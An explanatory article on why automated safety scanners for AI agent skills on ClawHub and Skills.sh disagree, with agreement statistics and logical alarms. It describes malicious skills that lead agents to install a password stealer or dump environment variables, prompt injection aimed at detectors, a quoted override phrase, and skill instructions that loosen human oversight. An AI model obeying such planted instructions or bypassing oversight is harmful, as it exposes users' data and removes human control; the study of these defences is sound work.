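# What disagreement among automated safety scanners reveals about evaluation reliability

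## The scanners and the measures of agreement

Automated safety scanners are programs that read a file, a piece of code, a prompt or an add-on for an AI agent and return a verdict on whether it is safe. Companies run them on messages and downloads, and public registries run them on what users upload, because there is too much for people to read. Scanners often return opposite verdicts on the same item, and how much to trust a verdict then depends on why they differ.

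One such item is a skill from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's own computer and can execute commands, change files and send network requests. A skill is a folder of instructions that the agent loads to learn a task. This one compiles the security results that ClawHub publishes about other skills into a report. ClawHub's *Skill Review* shows two results for it. All 65 vendors that checked it through VirusTotal, a service that passes files to dozens of antivirus products, found it clean. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, produced six findings, two of High severity. Both High findings point to one short function that looks for the user's VirusTotal access key, first in the computer's environment variables (named settings that often hold passwords) and then in a private settings file. The skill needs the key to look up results, but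 code written to steal the key would look much the same.

Neither result settles whether to install the skill. ClawHub calls the task largely legitimate but the disclosure incomplete, and advises users to install the skill only if they are willing to check its reports against the raw results. Malicious is the only status for which *Security Audits*, OpenClaw's guide to such reviews, tells users outright not to install a skill. The guide recommends a closer look for Review and Warn, and even a Pass "does not replace your own judgment". OpenClaw has also replaced VirusTotal in the list of scanners on its audit page with A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent.

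### Skills and prompt injection

The format's site, Agent Skills, defines an agent skill as a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. An agent reads only the names and descriptions of its skills when it starts. When a task matches a description, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled scripts as needed. Anthropic, which developed the format, warned in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) that a malicious skill can direct an agent to send data out, and advised users to read any skill from a less trusted source before using it.

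Most of a skill is ordinary prose, so the danger may lie in the prose rather than in any code. Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to override the instructions a developer or user has given a language model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which lets an attacker hide commands in data. The attacker may be the model's own user, who types the commands in (direct injection), or may plant them in a web page, document or email that the model reads later (indirect injection).

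### How each kind of scanner reaches a verdict

Antivirus engines check files against signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files, and against reputation records, which are attached to a file's digital fingerprint or to a web address. Many engines also use heuristics, which are rules of thumb for spotting suspicious traits in files that nobody has seen before. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes a collection of more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. The service passes on the engines' verdicts and leaves the reader to weigh them.

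*From Automation to Infection* (2026), by VirusTotal's staff, analyses a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that shows the limits of this method. No antivirus engine flagged the skill, and its folder held almost no code, but its instructions required users to download and run a program first. The Windows program, which several vendors detect as a trojan, was inside a password-protected archive. On the Mac, a disguised script downloaded a second file, which 16 engines flag. That file belongs to a malware family that steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Engines could recognise the final program, but it was not in the folder they scanned.

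Rule-based static analysis searches code and text, without running anything, for patterns that a person wrote in advance. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* has 64 such patterns. Some are plain text matches, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it at once. Others follow data through a program, from a stored password to a network connection. Tools differ in how they turn matches into a verdict. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection detectors, the rule-based detector flags a prompt if any one pattern matches. SkillSpector adds up points: 50 for a Critical issue, 25 for High, 10 for Medium and 5 for Low, with the total multiplied by 1.3 for executable scripts. A score up to 20 counts as safe, 21 to 50 calls for caution, and anything higher means "do not install". By this scoring, the six findings on the reporting skill total 85 before any multiplier, which means "do not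 install", although ClawHub considers the skill's task largely legitimate. A rule can detect a line that reads a key, but the match gives little information about why the line is there.

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead of following written rules. Their developers train a model on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless so that it can tell them apart. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small model of this kind, gives each text a score, which is 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a request that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions". It reads at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, so longer documents have to be split. It uses a narrow definition of an attack. According to a copy of Meta's documentation, hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it would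 do harm or succeed. The set-up steps in "Yahoo Finance" would probably fall outside that definition, since they ask for a download but don't try to override any instructions.

The remaining kind of scanner relies on a general language model to make the judgement. *PromptShield* (2025), a study of injection detectors, gives a typical prompt, which defines prompt injection and asks for a 1 if the input contains one and a 0 if not. A detector in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) asks a model whether an injection is present and flags the input when the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". VirusTotal's Code Insight uses a Gemini model to read the whole skill, starting from SKILL.md, and summarise what it does. Code Insight flagged "Yahoo Finance" because of the compulsory download. SkillSpector has an optional stage of the same type that compares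 what a skill claims to do with what its code appears to do, according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*. Such scanners can weigh purpose and context, but because they also read the attacker's text, an injection can target the detector itself, as the Gemini study points out.

### Accuracy against known answers

Suppose a registry holds 1,000 artifacts and someone knows for certain that 20 of them are bad. A scanner reads them all, with these invented results:

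| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Scanner passes | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe the table.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | truly bad ÷ all artifacts | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | bad and flagged ÷ all bad | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Specificity | harmless and passed ÷ all harmless | 931 ÷ 980 = 95% |
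| Precision | bad and flagged ÷ all flagged | 16 ÷ 65 = 25% |

The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, here 5%. Even at that rate, three out of four flags fall on harmless artifacts, because harmless artifacts are much more common. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the scanner. If 200 of the 1,000 artifacts were bad, this scanner would flag 160 of them and 40 harmless ones, and its precision would be 80%. NVIDIA puts SkillSpector's precision at about 87% with the language-model stage switched on, but the figure could be quite different on a registry with a different share of bad skills. The share of correct verdicts is also a poor guide, because it is 94.7% for the scanner in the table, while a program that passed every artifact would reach 98% without catching any bad ones.

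A scanner that produces a score can trade sensitivity for specificity by moving its cut-off, so the two should be reported together. Meta's model card reports a sensitivity of 97.5% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 88.7% for the smaller one, both at a cut-off that flags 1% of harmless English prompts.

All of these figures need a reference standard, the set of labels that the tester treats as correct. Sometimes people assign the labels after examining each artifact. Often another program assigns them, and researchers call these silver labels. Accuracy measured against silver labels shows how well a scanner matches that other program.

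### Agreement without known answers

Where nobody knows which artifacts are bad, it is still possible to compare scanners with each other. Take two invented scanners, A and B, that each flag 40 of 1,000 artifacts:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| A passes | 38 | 922 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of artifacts on which the two scanners return the same verdict, which here is (2 + 922) ÷ 1,000, or 92.4%. Nearly all of it comes from artifacts that neither scanner flags.

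Jaccard overlap leaves out the artifacts that neither scanner flags. It divides the number that both flag by the number that at least one flags. Here both scanners flag 2 artifacts and each flags another 38 alone, so the overlap is 2 ÷ (2 + 38 + 38), or about 3%.

Cohen's kappa asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If A and B each flagged 4% of artifacts at random, they would both flag 0.04 × 0.04 of them and both pass 0.96 × 0.96, which gives a chance agreement of 0.9232. The formula is

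kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

and here it gives (0.924 − 0.9232) ÷ (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.01. The scanners agree on more than nine artifacts in ten and do hardly better than two random number generators. Had they flagged 30 artifacts in common instead of 2, raw agreement would have risen only to 98%, while kappa would have jumped to 0.74.

The same thing happens with real skills. The counts in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) imply that VirusTotal and a static analyser agree on 87% of skills, with a kappa of 0.054.

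Kappa and Jaccard overlap can be low simply because one scanner flags far more than the other. Suppose A flags 40 artifacts and B flags 400, including all 40 of A's. Jaccard overlap is only 0.10 and kappa only 0.12, and these are the highest values possible with those totals. A low value may therefore mean that two scanners look at unrelated things, or only that one flags much more readily. Readers can tell which from the counts used to calculate it.

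Koc and colleagues count a status of suspicious or malicious as a flag. They treat clean, outdated, failed and missing results alike as no flag, so a scanner that crashed on a skill is counted the same as one that found it clean.

### Why two scanners disagree

The scanners in the ClawHub review of the reporting skill disagreed because they differ in scope. The antivirus vendors looked for malware and found none. SkillSpector also looks for excessive authority and undisclosed behaviour, and it found some, so both results can be correct.

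Two verdicts based on identical evidence can differ because the decision rules differ. In a sample result from OpenClaw, 2 of 64 vendors flag a skill as malicious and one more flags it as suspicious. Whether the skill counts as flagged overall depends on the threshold. In their paper on *MH-1M*, a collection of Android apps, Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) note that one or two detections may be a false alarm, that analysts generally accept eight or more as proof of malware, and that each user has to choose a number in between. The decision rule can also be applied outside the scanner. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it said that a suspicious verdict from Code Insight would put a warning on a skill. Yet an audit page from ClawHub (2026) displays the status Pass above a VirusTotal analysis that concludes the skill is suspicious.

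Scanners that use a language model can vary at random, since the model may answer differently when given the same input twice. Static analysis is deterministic, so the same rules applied to the same file give the same findings. A verdict that changes after an update reflects a change in the scanner rather than random variation. VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* tells the owner of a wrongly flagged file to have it analysed again, because the vendor may have corrected its signatures in the meantime.

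The remaining explanation is error, where a scanner gives the wrong answer to a question it was supposed to answer. The security firm Trail of Bits published a malicious skill that claims to summarise a spreadsheet file but also prints every environment variable on the computer. In a sample run that accompanies OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a program for running several skill scanners at once, Cisco's scanner rated this skill safe, with no findings. SkillSpector gave it a score of 31 and advised caution. (Under SkillSpector's published points, one High and one Medium finding would score at least 35, so the points do not fully account for its scores.) The safe rating is certainly wrong, because the skill's makers built it to be malicious.

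A difference in scope is easy to confuse with an error unless the reader knows what each label is meant to cover. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard labelled the input "hello!" an injection, which looks like an error. The *PromptShield* researchers asked the developers and learned that a different label, "jailbreak", came closer to what most people mean by prompt injection, so they used that label instead. Meta dropped the "injection" label from the next version because it had proved too broad to be useful.

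A scanner is reliable if it returns consistent verdicts, and a group of scanners is reliable if its members agree on the same question. Verdicts are valid if they are correct. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as when the antivirus engines that scanned "Yahoo Finance" all passed it, though the skill led its users to a password stealer. Inconsistency is more informative, because a scanner that flags an unchanged file on one run and passes it on the next, when the question is also unchanged, has been wrong at least once.

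## What happens when a registry runs several scanners on the same skills

ClawHub runs three scanners on each new skill before adding it to its catalogue. OpenClaw had expected the three to flag mostly the same skills, but found that "they barely overlap at all". The figures come from ClawHub Security Signals, a June 2026 study in which Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results on 67,453 skills. All six authors work either for the OpenClaw Foundation, the registry's own foundation, or for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. One of them, Nir Paz, is also the lead author of a paper presenting that scanner. Both employers have an interest in how readers interpret the results, but the dataset is public, so anyone can check the counts.

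### How often the three scanners flag the same skill

The dataset holds the latest public version of each skill as of 31 May 2026, with results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own static analyser. The static analyser's most common findings are commands that run other programs (1,428 skills), code that reads passwords from environment variables (1,298) and passwords or keys written out in the files (1,219). Each scanner covered about 98% of the skills, but the scanners flagged very different numbers of skills.

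| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.75% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.71% |

The flags fall into these combinations:

| Scanners that flag the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.19% |
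| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.17% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry. Koc and colleagues stress that 81.9% of these (29,153) were flagged by only one scanner. SkillSpector accounts for 26,527 of those, so the percentage mostly reflects how often SkillSpector raises advisories. The other two scanners seldom flag a skill alone. Another scanner also flagged 82% of the skills that static analysis flagged and 65% of those that VirusTotal flagged. These percentages overstate the agreement because a scanner that flags half of a registry will match about half of any other scanner's flags by chance.

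### Chance agreement and the ceiling on kappa

VirusTotal flagged 5,225 of the 67,453 skills, and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. If they flagged skills independently of each other, about 2,545 skills would have both flags. The actual number is 3,286, which is 29% higher. The standard deviation expected from random variation is only about 35 skills, so chance does not explain the excess. The excess is still small, since SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 48% of the rest.

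Cohen's kappa for this pair is 0.045, which looks like no agreement at all. But kappa could not have been high, whatever the scanners did. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, so the two scanners can share at most 5,225 flags. In that best case they would also both pass the 34,597 skills that SkillSpector did not flag, and they would still disagree on the remaining 27,631. The ceiling follows from these totals:

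chance agreement = (0.0775 × 0.4871) + (0.9225 × 0.5129) = 0.511

highest possible raw agreement = (5,225 + 34,597) ÷ 67,453 = 0.590

highest possible kappa = (0.590 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511) = 0.16

The observed kappa of 0.045 is therefore a little over a quarter of the maximum possible. Koc and colleagues call the agreement "slight", following a common scale on which that word covers kappas up to 0.20. With these flag rates, agreement would still have been "slight" even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did. Jaccard overlap is also limited here, to a maximum of 5,225 ÷ 32,856, or 0.16, and the observed value was 0.094.

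The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

| Pair | Flags in common | Expected by chance | Most possible | Jaccard | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 5,225 | 0.094 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 4,434 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.14 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 4,434 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.91 |

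All three pairs of scanners have similarly low kappas, but they differ in how close they come to the highest kappa their flag rates allow. Static analysis and SkillSpector reach 59% of their maximum, which is fairly good agreement for two scanners with such different flag rates. VirusTotal and static analysis reach 6% of theirs. Unequal flag rates can't explain why those two flag so few of the same skills, because they flag similar numbers overall.

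The ceiling is calculated with the flag rates held fixed, but those rates depend on chosen cut-offs. In the sample rows Koc and colleagues show with the dataset, SkillSpector labels a score of 20 clean and a score of 26 suspicious, which fits the limit of 20 in its documentation. If the study had counted only scores above 50 as flags, SkillSpector would have flagged fewer skills, and every figure for the two scanner pairs that include it would be different.

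### Flags and the registry's final verdict

ClawHub also gives each skill a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. A language model, GPT-5.5 for nearly all skills, assigns it based on the three scanners' results and the skill's origin and moderation history. The share of skills that each scanner flagged differs greatly between verdicts.

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flags | Static analysis flags | SkillSpector flags | No scanner flags |
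|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

A suspicious verdict means users should review the skill before trusting it. SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the skills with this verdict, and for 56.3% of them it was the only scanner to do so. The pattern reverses among the 206 malicious skills, of which VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the different scopes of the two scanners.

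Two of their examples show that a verdict can depend on what a skill discloses. The skill gumadeiras/roku, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, lets an agent control a Roku television device, as it claims. It also accepts commands through Telegram and a local channel between programs, without clear access control, and does not properly disclose this. VirusTotal and static analysis passed it, SkillSpector gave it 100 out of 100, and the final verdict is "suspicious". A skill that copies meeting notes to local files also scored 100, but its verdict is "clean" because it is open about using the owner's logged-in session.

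The other example, pkiv/browse, automates a web browser and openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and other bot detection. Its verdict is malicious, although the person who installs it may not be the victim. Koc and colleagues compare it to the hacking tools that security companies class as potentially unwanted, and think a registry can reasonably refuse to distribute it even if malware scanners find nothing. "Malicious" therefore includes breaches of the registry's policy as well as attacks on users, which helps explain why no scanner flagged 50 of the 206 malicious skills.

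The reversal is weaker evidence of specialisation than it appears. The final verdict is a silver label issued by a model that receives VirusTotal's result as input, so VirusTotal flags and malicious verdicts may match partly because the model relies on that result. Koc and colleagues point out a similar circularity between SkillSpector and the verdict, because both rely partly on language models.

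The malicious group is also small and possibly repetitive. In February, VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills, all built on a similar pattern, to a single ClawHub account, so the 206 verdicts could represent far fewer separate attacks. The dataset covers only public skills, and OpenClaw says ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that VirusTotal's language model classifies as malicious, so some of the clearest cases may be missing.

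SkillSpector flagged 6.8% of the malicious skills, about a fifth of its rate for clean skills. This is strange even if SkillSpector doesn't check for malware, because such a scanner would presumably flag malicious skills about as often as other skills, for unrelated reasons such as excessive permissions. Malware skills may be short and simple, with few features that SkillSpector flags. Missing results could also explain the low rate. SkillSpector has no clean or suspicious status for 1,247 skills in the dataset, and the table counts a missing result as no flag. If many of the 192 unflagged malicious skills are among those 1,247, we can infer little from the low rate about what SkillSpector can detect.

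### Five scanners on Skills.sh

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared scanners on two registries. ClawHub hosts the skills it lists, while Skills.sh lists skills kept in their authors' repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers collected the results that each registry publishes and added two more scanners, Cisco's skill scanner and a prompt for the language model GPT-5.3. Individual scanners flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of skills.

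| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | not run |
| GPT-5.3 with the researchers' prompt | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not run |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| agent-trust-hub | not run | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not run | 7.7% |
| Socket | not run | 3.8% |

The two ends of that range come from different registries, so part of the gap could come from differences in the skills. On ClawHub, 44.1% of skills contain scripts, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. The two scanners that ran on both registries did flag a larger share on ClawHub, but the differences are modest compared with the gaps between scanners on the same registry. On Skills.sh, for example, the GPT-5.3 prompt flagged seven times as large a share as Socket.

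Flag rates can also change quickly. In the data Holzbauer and colleagues collected in March 2026, VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned, compared with 7.75% of those in the May snapshot. The number of flags grew only from 4,421 to 5,225 while the registry grew about fourfold. These totals don't show whether newer skills were safer, ClawHub removed many flagged ones, or VirusTotal's analysis became less strict.

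A fair comparison needs every scanner to read the same skills. Five scanners had results for the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh:

| Number of scanners that flag the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| Five | 33 |

The scanners flagged 8,402 skills between them, and 72% of those were flagged by only one. All five agreed on 33, or 0.12% of the skills they had in common. Holzbauer and colleagues correctly conclude that consensus is rare, but it is far more common than chance would predict. The flags in the table total 11,747, so the average scanner flagged 8.7% of the skills. Five independent scanners with that average would be expected to agree on at most 0.13 flagged skills, so probably none. For ClawHub, the corresponding figure is 167 skills expected by chance, compared with 468 observed. In both registries the scanners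 are responding to something in common, at least on a small number of skills.

The overlaps between pairs of scanners are lopsided. The GPT-5.3 prompt flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.2% of those that the prompt flagged. Both percentages count the skills that both scanners flagged, but each divides by a different scanner's total. They imply that the prompt flagged about 3.2 times as many skills as Cisco's scanner, and that the pair's Jaccard overlap is about 8%, close to the figures from ClawHub. Reporting only the 33% would make the scanners appear to agree much more than reporting only the 10.2%.

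The share of items flagged also rises as a registry adds scanners or groups skills together. The scanners that Skills.sh uses flagged 19.3% of its skills at least once. If a single flagged skill makes a repository count as malicious, 45.9% of repositories do, as do 61.4% of those whose skills have more than 1,000 installations. Holzbauer and colleagues attribute the increase to repositories that hold many skills, since each additional skill is another chance of a flag.

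### The dispute over what low overlap means

Koc and colleagues believe the scanners disagree because they specialise: VirusTotal finds known malware, static analysis finds dangerous code, and SkillSpector finds risks in what a skill tells an agent to do. They write that the low overlap "does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners themselves", and conclude that a registry needs all three. OpenClaw gives the same explanation and adds that, because the scanners differ, a language model needs to weigh their results, which is how OpenClaw reaches its own final verdict.

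The content of the flags gives this reading some support. SkillSpector's most common finding, on 9,641 skills, is that a skill has more authority than it needs, which no antivirus engine checks. Its data-exfiltration findings, about data leaving the user's computer, are slightly more common among clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996). For example, an email summariser that sends summaries to a channel the user has chosen is moving data out as intended. Koc and colleagues say such findings are advisories, not accusations.

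*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the question matters. It studied instructions in skills that loosen human oversight of an agent, and guardrails that tighten it. It tested how well Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector found the loosening instructions, and scored them by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. The best scanner configuration reached 0.36. When the researchers asked the scanners' underlying language model their own question about oversight, instead of whether the skill was malicious, the F1 rose to 0.65. Scope doesn't explain every wrong flag, though, because in most configurations 23% to 29% of the scanners' flags fell on guardrails, which make a skill safer.

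Specialisation does not easily explain why VirusTotal and static analysis have the lowest overlap relative to their ceiling, at 6%. Koc and colleagues place both in the same layer, where they examine the files in the bundle, and put SkillSpector partly in another. If scope were the main cause of low overlap, VirusTotal and static analysis should come closest to their ceiling. Differences in method could still explain the result, since signatures of known malware and rules about risky commands may pick out different files, but that is a narrower claim than saying the scanners cover separate layers of risk.

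The scanners' scopes may also be less distinct than the study describes. Koc and colleagues describe VirusTotal's evidence as signatures and reputation. But ClawHub's original arrangement with VirusTotal used verdicts from Code Insight, which uses a language model, and OpenClaw automatically approved skills that Code Insight classified as benign. A results page from April, ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026), lists the source of the verdict as "palm", apparently named after an earlier Google language model, and includes a Code Insight summary.

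The dataset has signs of this. Three of the sample rows Koc and colleagues show have a VirusTotal status of suspicious although no antivirus engine detected anything. One of these skills removes the background from images. None of the 66 engines that returned a result detected anything, SkillSpector scored it 0, and the model behind the final verdict called it clean but advised users to review the remote installer before running it. If Code Insight produced the VirusTotal flag, as seems likely, then two scanners with language models read the same instructions and reached opposite conclusions. Three rows are too few to show how many of the 5,225 VirusTotal flags arose this way, but someone could count them because the dataset records engine detections for each skill.

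Holzbauer and colleagues favour a different explanation, that many of the flags are false alarms. They argue that scanners misclassify skills by reading each one in isolation. When they checked flagged skills against the surrounding project, few still looked suspicious. Flag counts fit this explanation as well as they fit specialisation. If each scanner misjudges harmless skills in its own way, the false alarms will fall on different skills and the overlap will be low.

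Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined ClawHub again in June and, in *After the Party*, reject the inference that low overlap means the scanners specialise. They compared VirusTotal, static analysis and a language-model scanner on the 61,990 skills with a usable result from all three, which excludes the missing results that Koc and colleagues had counted as passes. The scanners still disagreed on 23,702 skills (38%), and all three flagged only 446, so missing results do not explain the low overlap. Most flags were also mild. VirusTotal rated 4,643 skills suspicious and 210 malicious, while the language-model scanner rated 22,862 suspicious and one malicious.

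Xiong and Zhang attribute the weak overlap to "measurement ambiguity". The scanners examine different features and apply different decision rules, so a count of shared flags mixes the effects of those differences with any errors. This complicates the specialisation argument. If the scanners test for different things, as Koc and colleagues hold, a kappa near zero is no evidence about their reliability. But every split means that one of them is wrong if they test for the same thing. Kappa doesn't show which case applies, so readers have to decide that before they can interpret it.

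Xiong and Zhang say that showing two scanners complement each other requires a conditional analysis, in which researchers take artifacts whose true status is known and check what each scanner catches among those the other misses. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes such an analysis of 731 agent sessions in which an attack is known to have taken effect. A scanner that read the descriptions of the agent's tools before each session caught 116 of the attacks, and a detector that examined the agent's actions afterwards caught 674. Both caught 108, for a Jaccard overlap of 16%.

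Since every session was an attack, these counts do show what each defence adds. The detector caught 566 of the 615 attacks that the scanner missed, while the scanner caught 8 of the 57 that the detector missed. The overlap was low almost entirely because the detector caught attacks that the scanner missed, so anyone already using the detector would gain very little from adding the scanner. The analysis doesn't cover false alarms, and measuring them would require a similar count of harmless sessions.

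ClawHub's public data do not allow the same test. Koc and colleagues say that people have independently verified some skills in the collection as malicious, but the first release does not include those labels. Without them, the 1,939 skills that VirusTotal flagged and SkillSpector did not could all be malware that SkillSpector missed, which would make VirusTotal indispensable, or all be false alarms, which would mean VirusTotal adds nothing to SkillSpector except work for reviewers. The flag counts, Jaccard overlap and kappa would be the same in both cases.

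The counts also don't show how many bad skills got past every scanner. The 31,853 skills that no scanner flagged raise the agreement between scanners whether or not they are safe. Human reviewers audited a small sample for Xiong and Zhang and judged that some of the unflagged skills should have been flagged.

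## What disagreement proves when the right answer is unknown

ClawHub's public data contain no confirmed labels, but disagreement can still prove that scanners make mistakes. If two scanners apply the same yes-or-no test to a skill, such as whether it is bad, and one flags it while the other passes it, at least one of them is wrong.

Xiong and Zhang had three verdicts on each of 61,990 skills, and the scanners split on 23,702 of them. Each split contains at least one wrong verdict, so the share of wrong verdicts is at least

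23,702 ÷ (3 × 61,990) = 12.7%

The average accuracy of the three scanners is therefore at most 87.3%. They can't all be 90% accurate, although one or two of them could be.

The true figure is 12.7% only if the majority was right in every split and the scanners were never wrong together. Whenever the lone scanner was right, the other two were wrong, so that skill had two errors instead of one. The errors may also be spread very unevenly among the scanners. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 skills, so if the majority was always right, that scanner was wrong on at least 26% of all skills.

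With more than three scanners, the smallest possible number of errors on a skill is the size of the minority. Five scanners checked 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, and 6,200 skills had one dissenter while 2,169 had two. At least 10,538 of the 135,555 verdicts (7.8%) were therefore wrong. The lower figure doesn't mean that these scanners are better, because five programs that passed every skill would never disagree and their minimum would be zero.

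### An alarm that needs no answer key

Overall accuracy is a weak requirement when bad skills are rare. A stricter requirement is that every scanner reaches some minimum on both sensitivity and specificity. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a method that can test this requirement for classifiers with any number of labels.

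For scanners, the number of truly bad skills is unknown, so the method tries every whole number from zero to the size of the registry. Each number comes with constraints. For example, a scanner's correct flags and false alarms must add up to its total flags, and its correct flags cannot outnumber the bad skills. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving sets of such constraints, then shows whether any combination of right and wrong verdicts would let every scanner meet the requirement. If no combination does, whatever the number of bad skills, at least one scanner has failed and the alarm goes off.

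*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* by Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) gives an example in which two classifiers label 100 items. In scanner terms, one flags 60 and the other flags 20. If 60 items are bad, the second scanner caught at most a third of them, short of the required 50%. But if only 30 are bad, the second could have caught 20 of them and the first all 30, with 30 false alarms among the 70 harmless items. Both would then meet the requirement, so the alarm does not go off.

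For a pair of scanners, the alarm depends on how often one flags a skill that the other passes. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector flagged 29,570 skills that VirusTotal did not. Each is either a bad skill that VirusTotal missed or a harmless one that SkillSpector wrongly flagged. Suppose both scanners had a sensitivity and specificity of at least x. VirusTotal would then miss at most a share 1 − x of the bad skills, and SkillSpector would wrongly flag at most a share 1 − x of the harmless ones, so these errors could cover at most a share 1 − x of all skills. The 29,570 skills are 43.8% of the registry, so x cannot exceed 56.2%, and requiring more than that of both scanners would set off the alarm. These counts treat a missing VirusTotal result as a pass, but leaving out the skills without one would raise the limit to 58% at most.

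The ceiling for VirusTotal and static analysis is very different, at 93.1%, because VirusTotal flagged 4,639 skills (6.9% of the registry) that static analysis did not. A registry that required 90% could not conclude from this disagreement that either scanner fell short, even though their kappa is only 0.054. Both scanners could be that good if only about 600 skills were bad and nearly all the other flags were false alarms.

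Corrada-Emmanuel tried the method on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders choose the better of two language-model answers or declare a tie. A panel of the benchmark's authors chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose the first 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. The 25 correct verdicts could be split among these three labels in 351 ways, and in none of them could both graders have been more than 46% correct on every label. GPT-4's actual performance on ties was below that limit, matching the majority vote of human experts on only about 14% of them.

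Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) stresses in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that the alarm has no false positives, because it goes off only when it is logically impossible for every scanner to succeed. It cannot identify which scanner is at fault, since a different one may fail at each assumed number of bad skills. But if the question has no single right answer for each item, the alarm may go off even though no scanner is defective.

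An alarm based on disagreement never goes off when the scanners are unanimous, because their shared verdicts could all be correct, though they could also all be wrong. A version of the alarm that uses only each scanner's totals can miss even complete disagreement. Two scanners that each flag 50 of 100 skills have the same totals even if they flagged opposite halves. Comparing their verdicts skill by skill reveals the disagreement.

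Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues liken the alarm to a smoke detector and recommend using enough classifiers that they are unlikely to all fail at once. Adding scanners helps less if they tend to fail together, because five engines that copied the same faulty signature list would agree perfectly.

### Why overlap does not reveal the number of bad skills

The alarm doesn't estimate how many skills are bad, but capture–recapture, a method from ecology, appears to do so from the overlap alone. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If 13% of the second sample carry marks, the first catch was probably about 13% of the population. *Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* applies the same reasoning to patients who appear in laboratory and hospital records.

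VirusTotal's 5,225 flags can stand for the first catch and static analysis's 4,434 for the second. They have 586 skills in common, so the estimate is

5,225 × 4,434 ÷ 586 ≈ 39,500

By this reckoning 59% of the 67,453 skills are bad, and about 30,000 bad skills escaped both scanners.

The figure is meaningless, mainly because the method assumes that every case on each list is real. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study, lists this as a condition, along with two independent sources with a strictly identical case definition. Scanners produce false alarms, which distort the result badly. Two scanners that flagged 5,225 and 4,434 skills at random would share about 343, and the formula would then estimate roughly 67,453 bad skills, the whole registry, even if none were bad. The estimate for ClawHub is lower only because the real overlap is 1.7 times what chance would produce.

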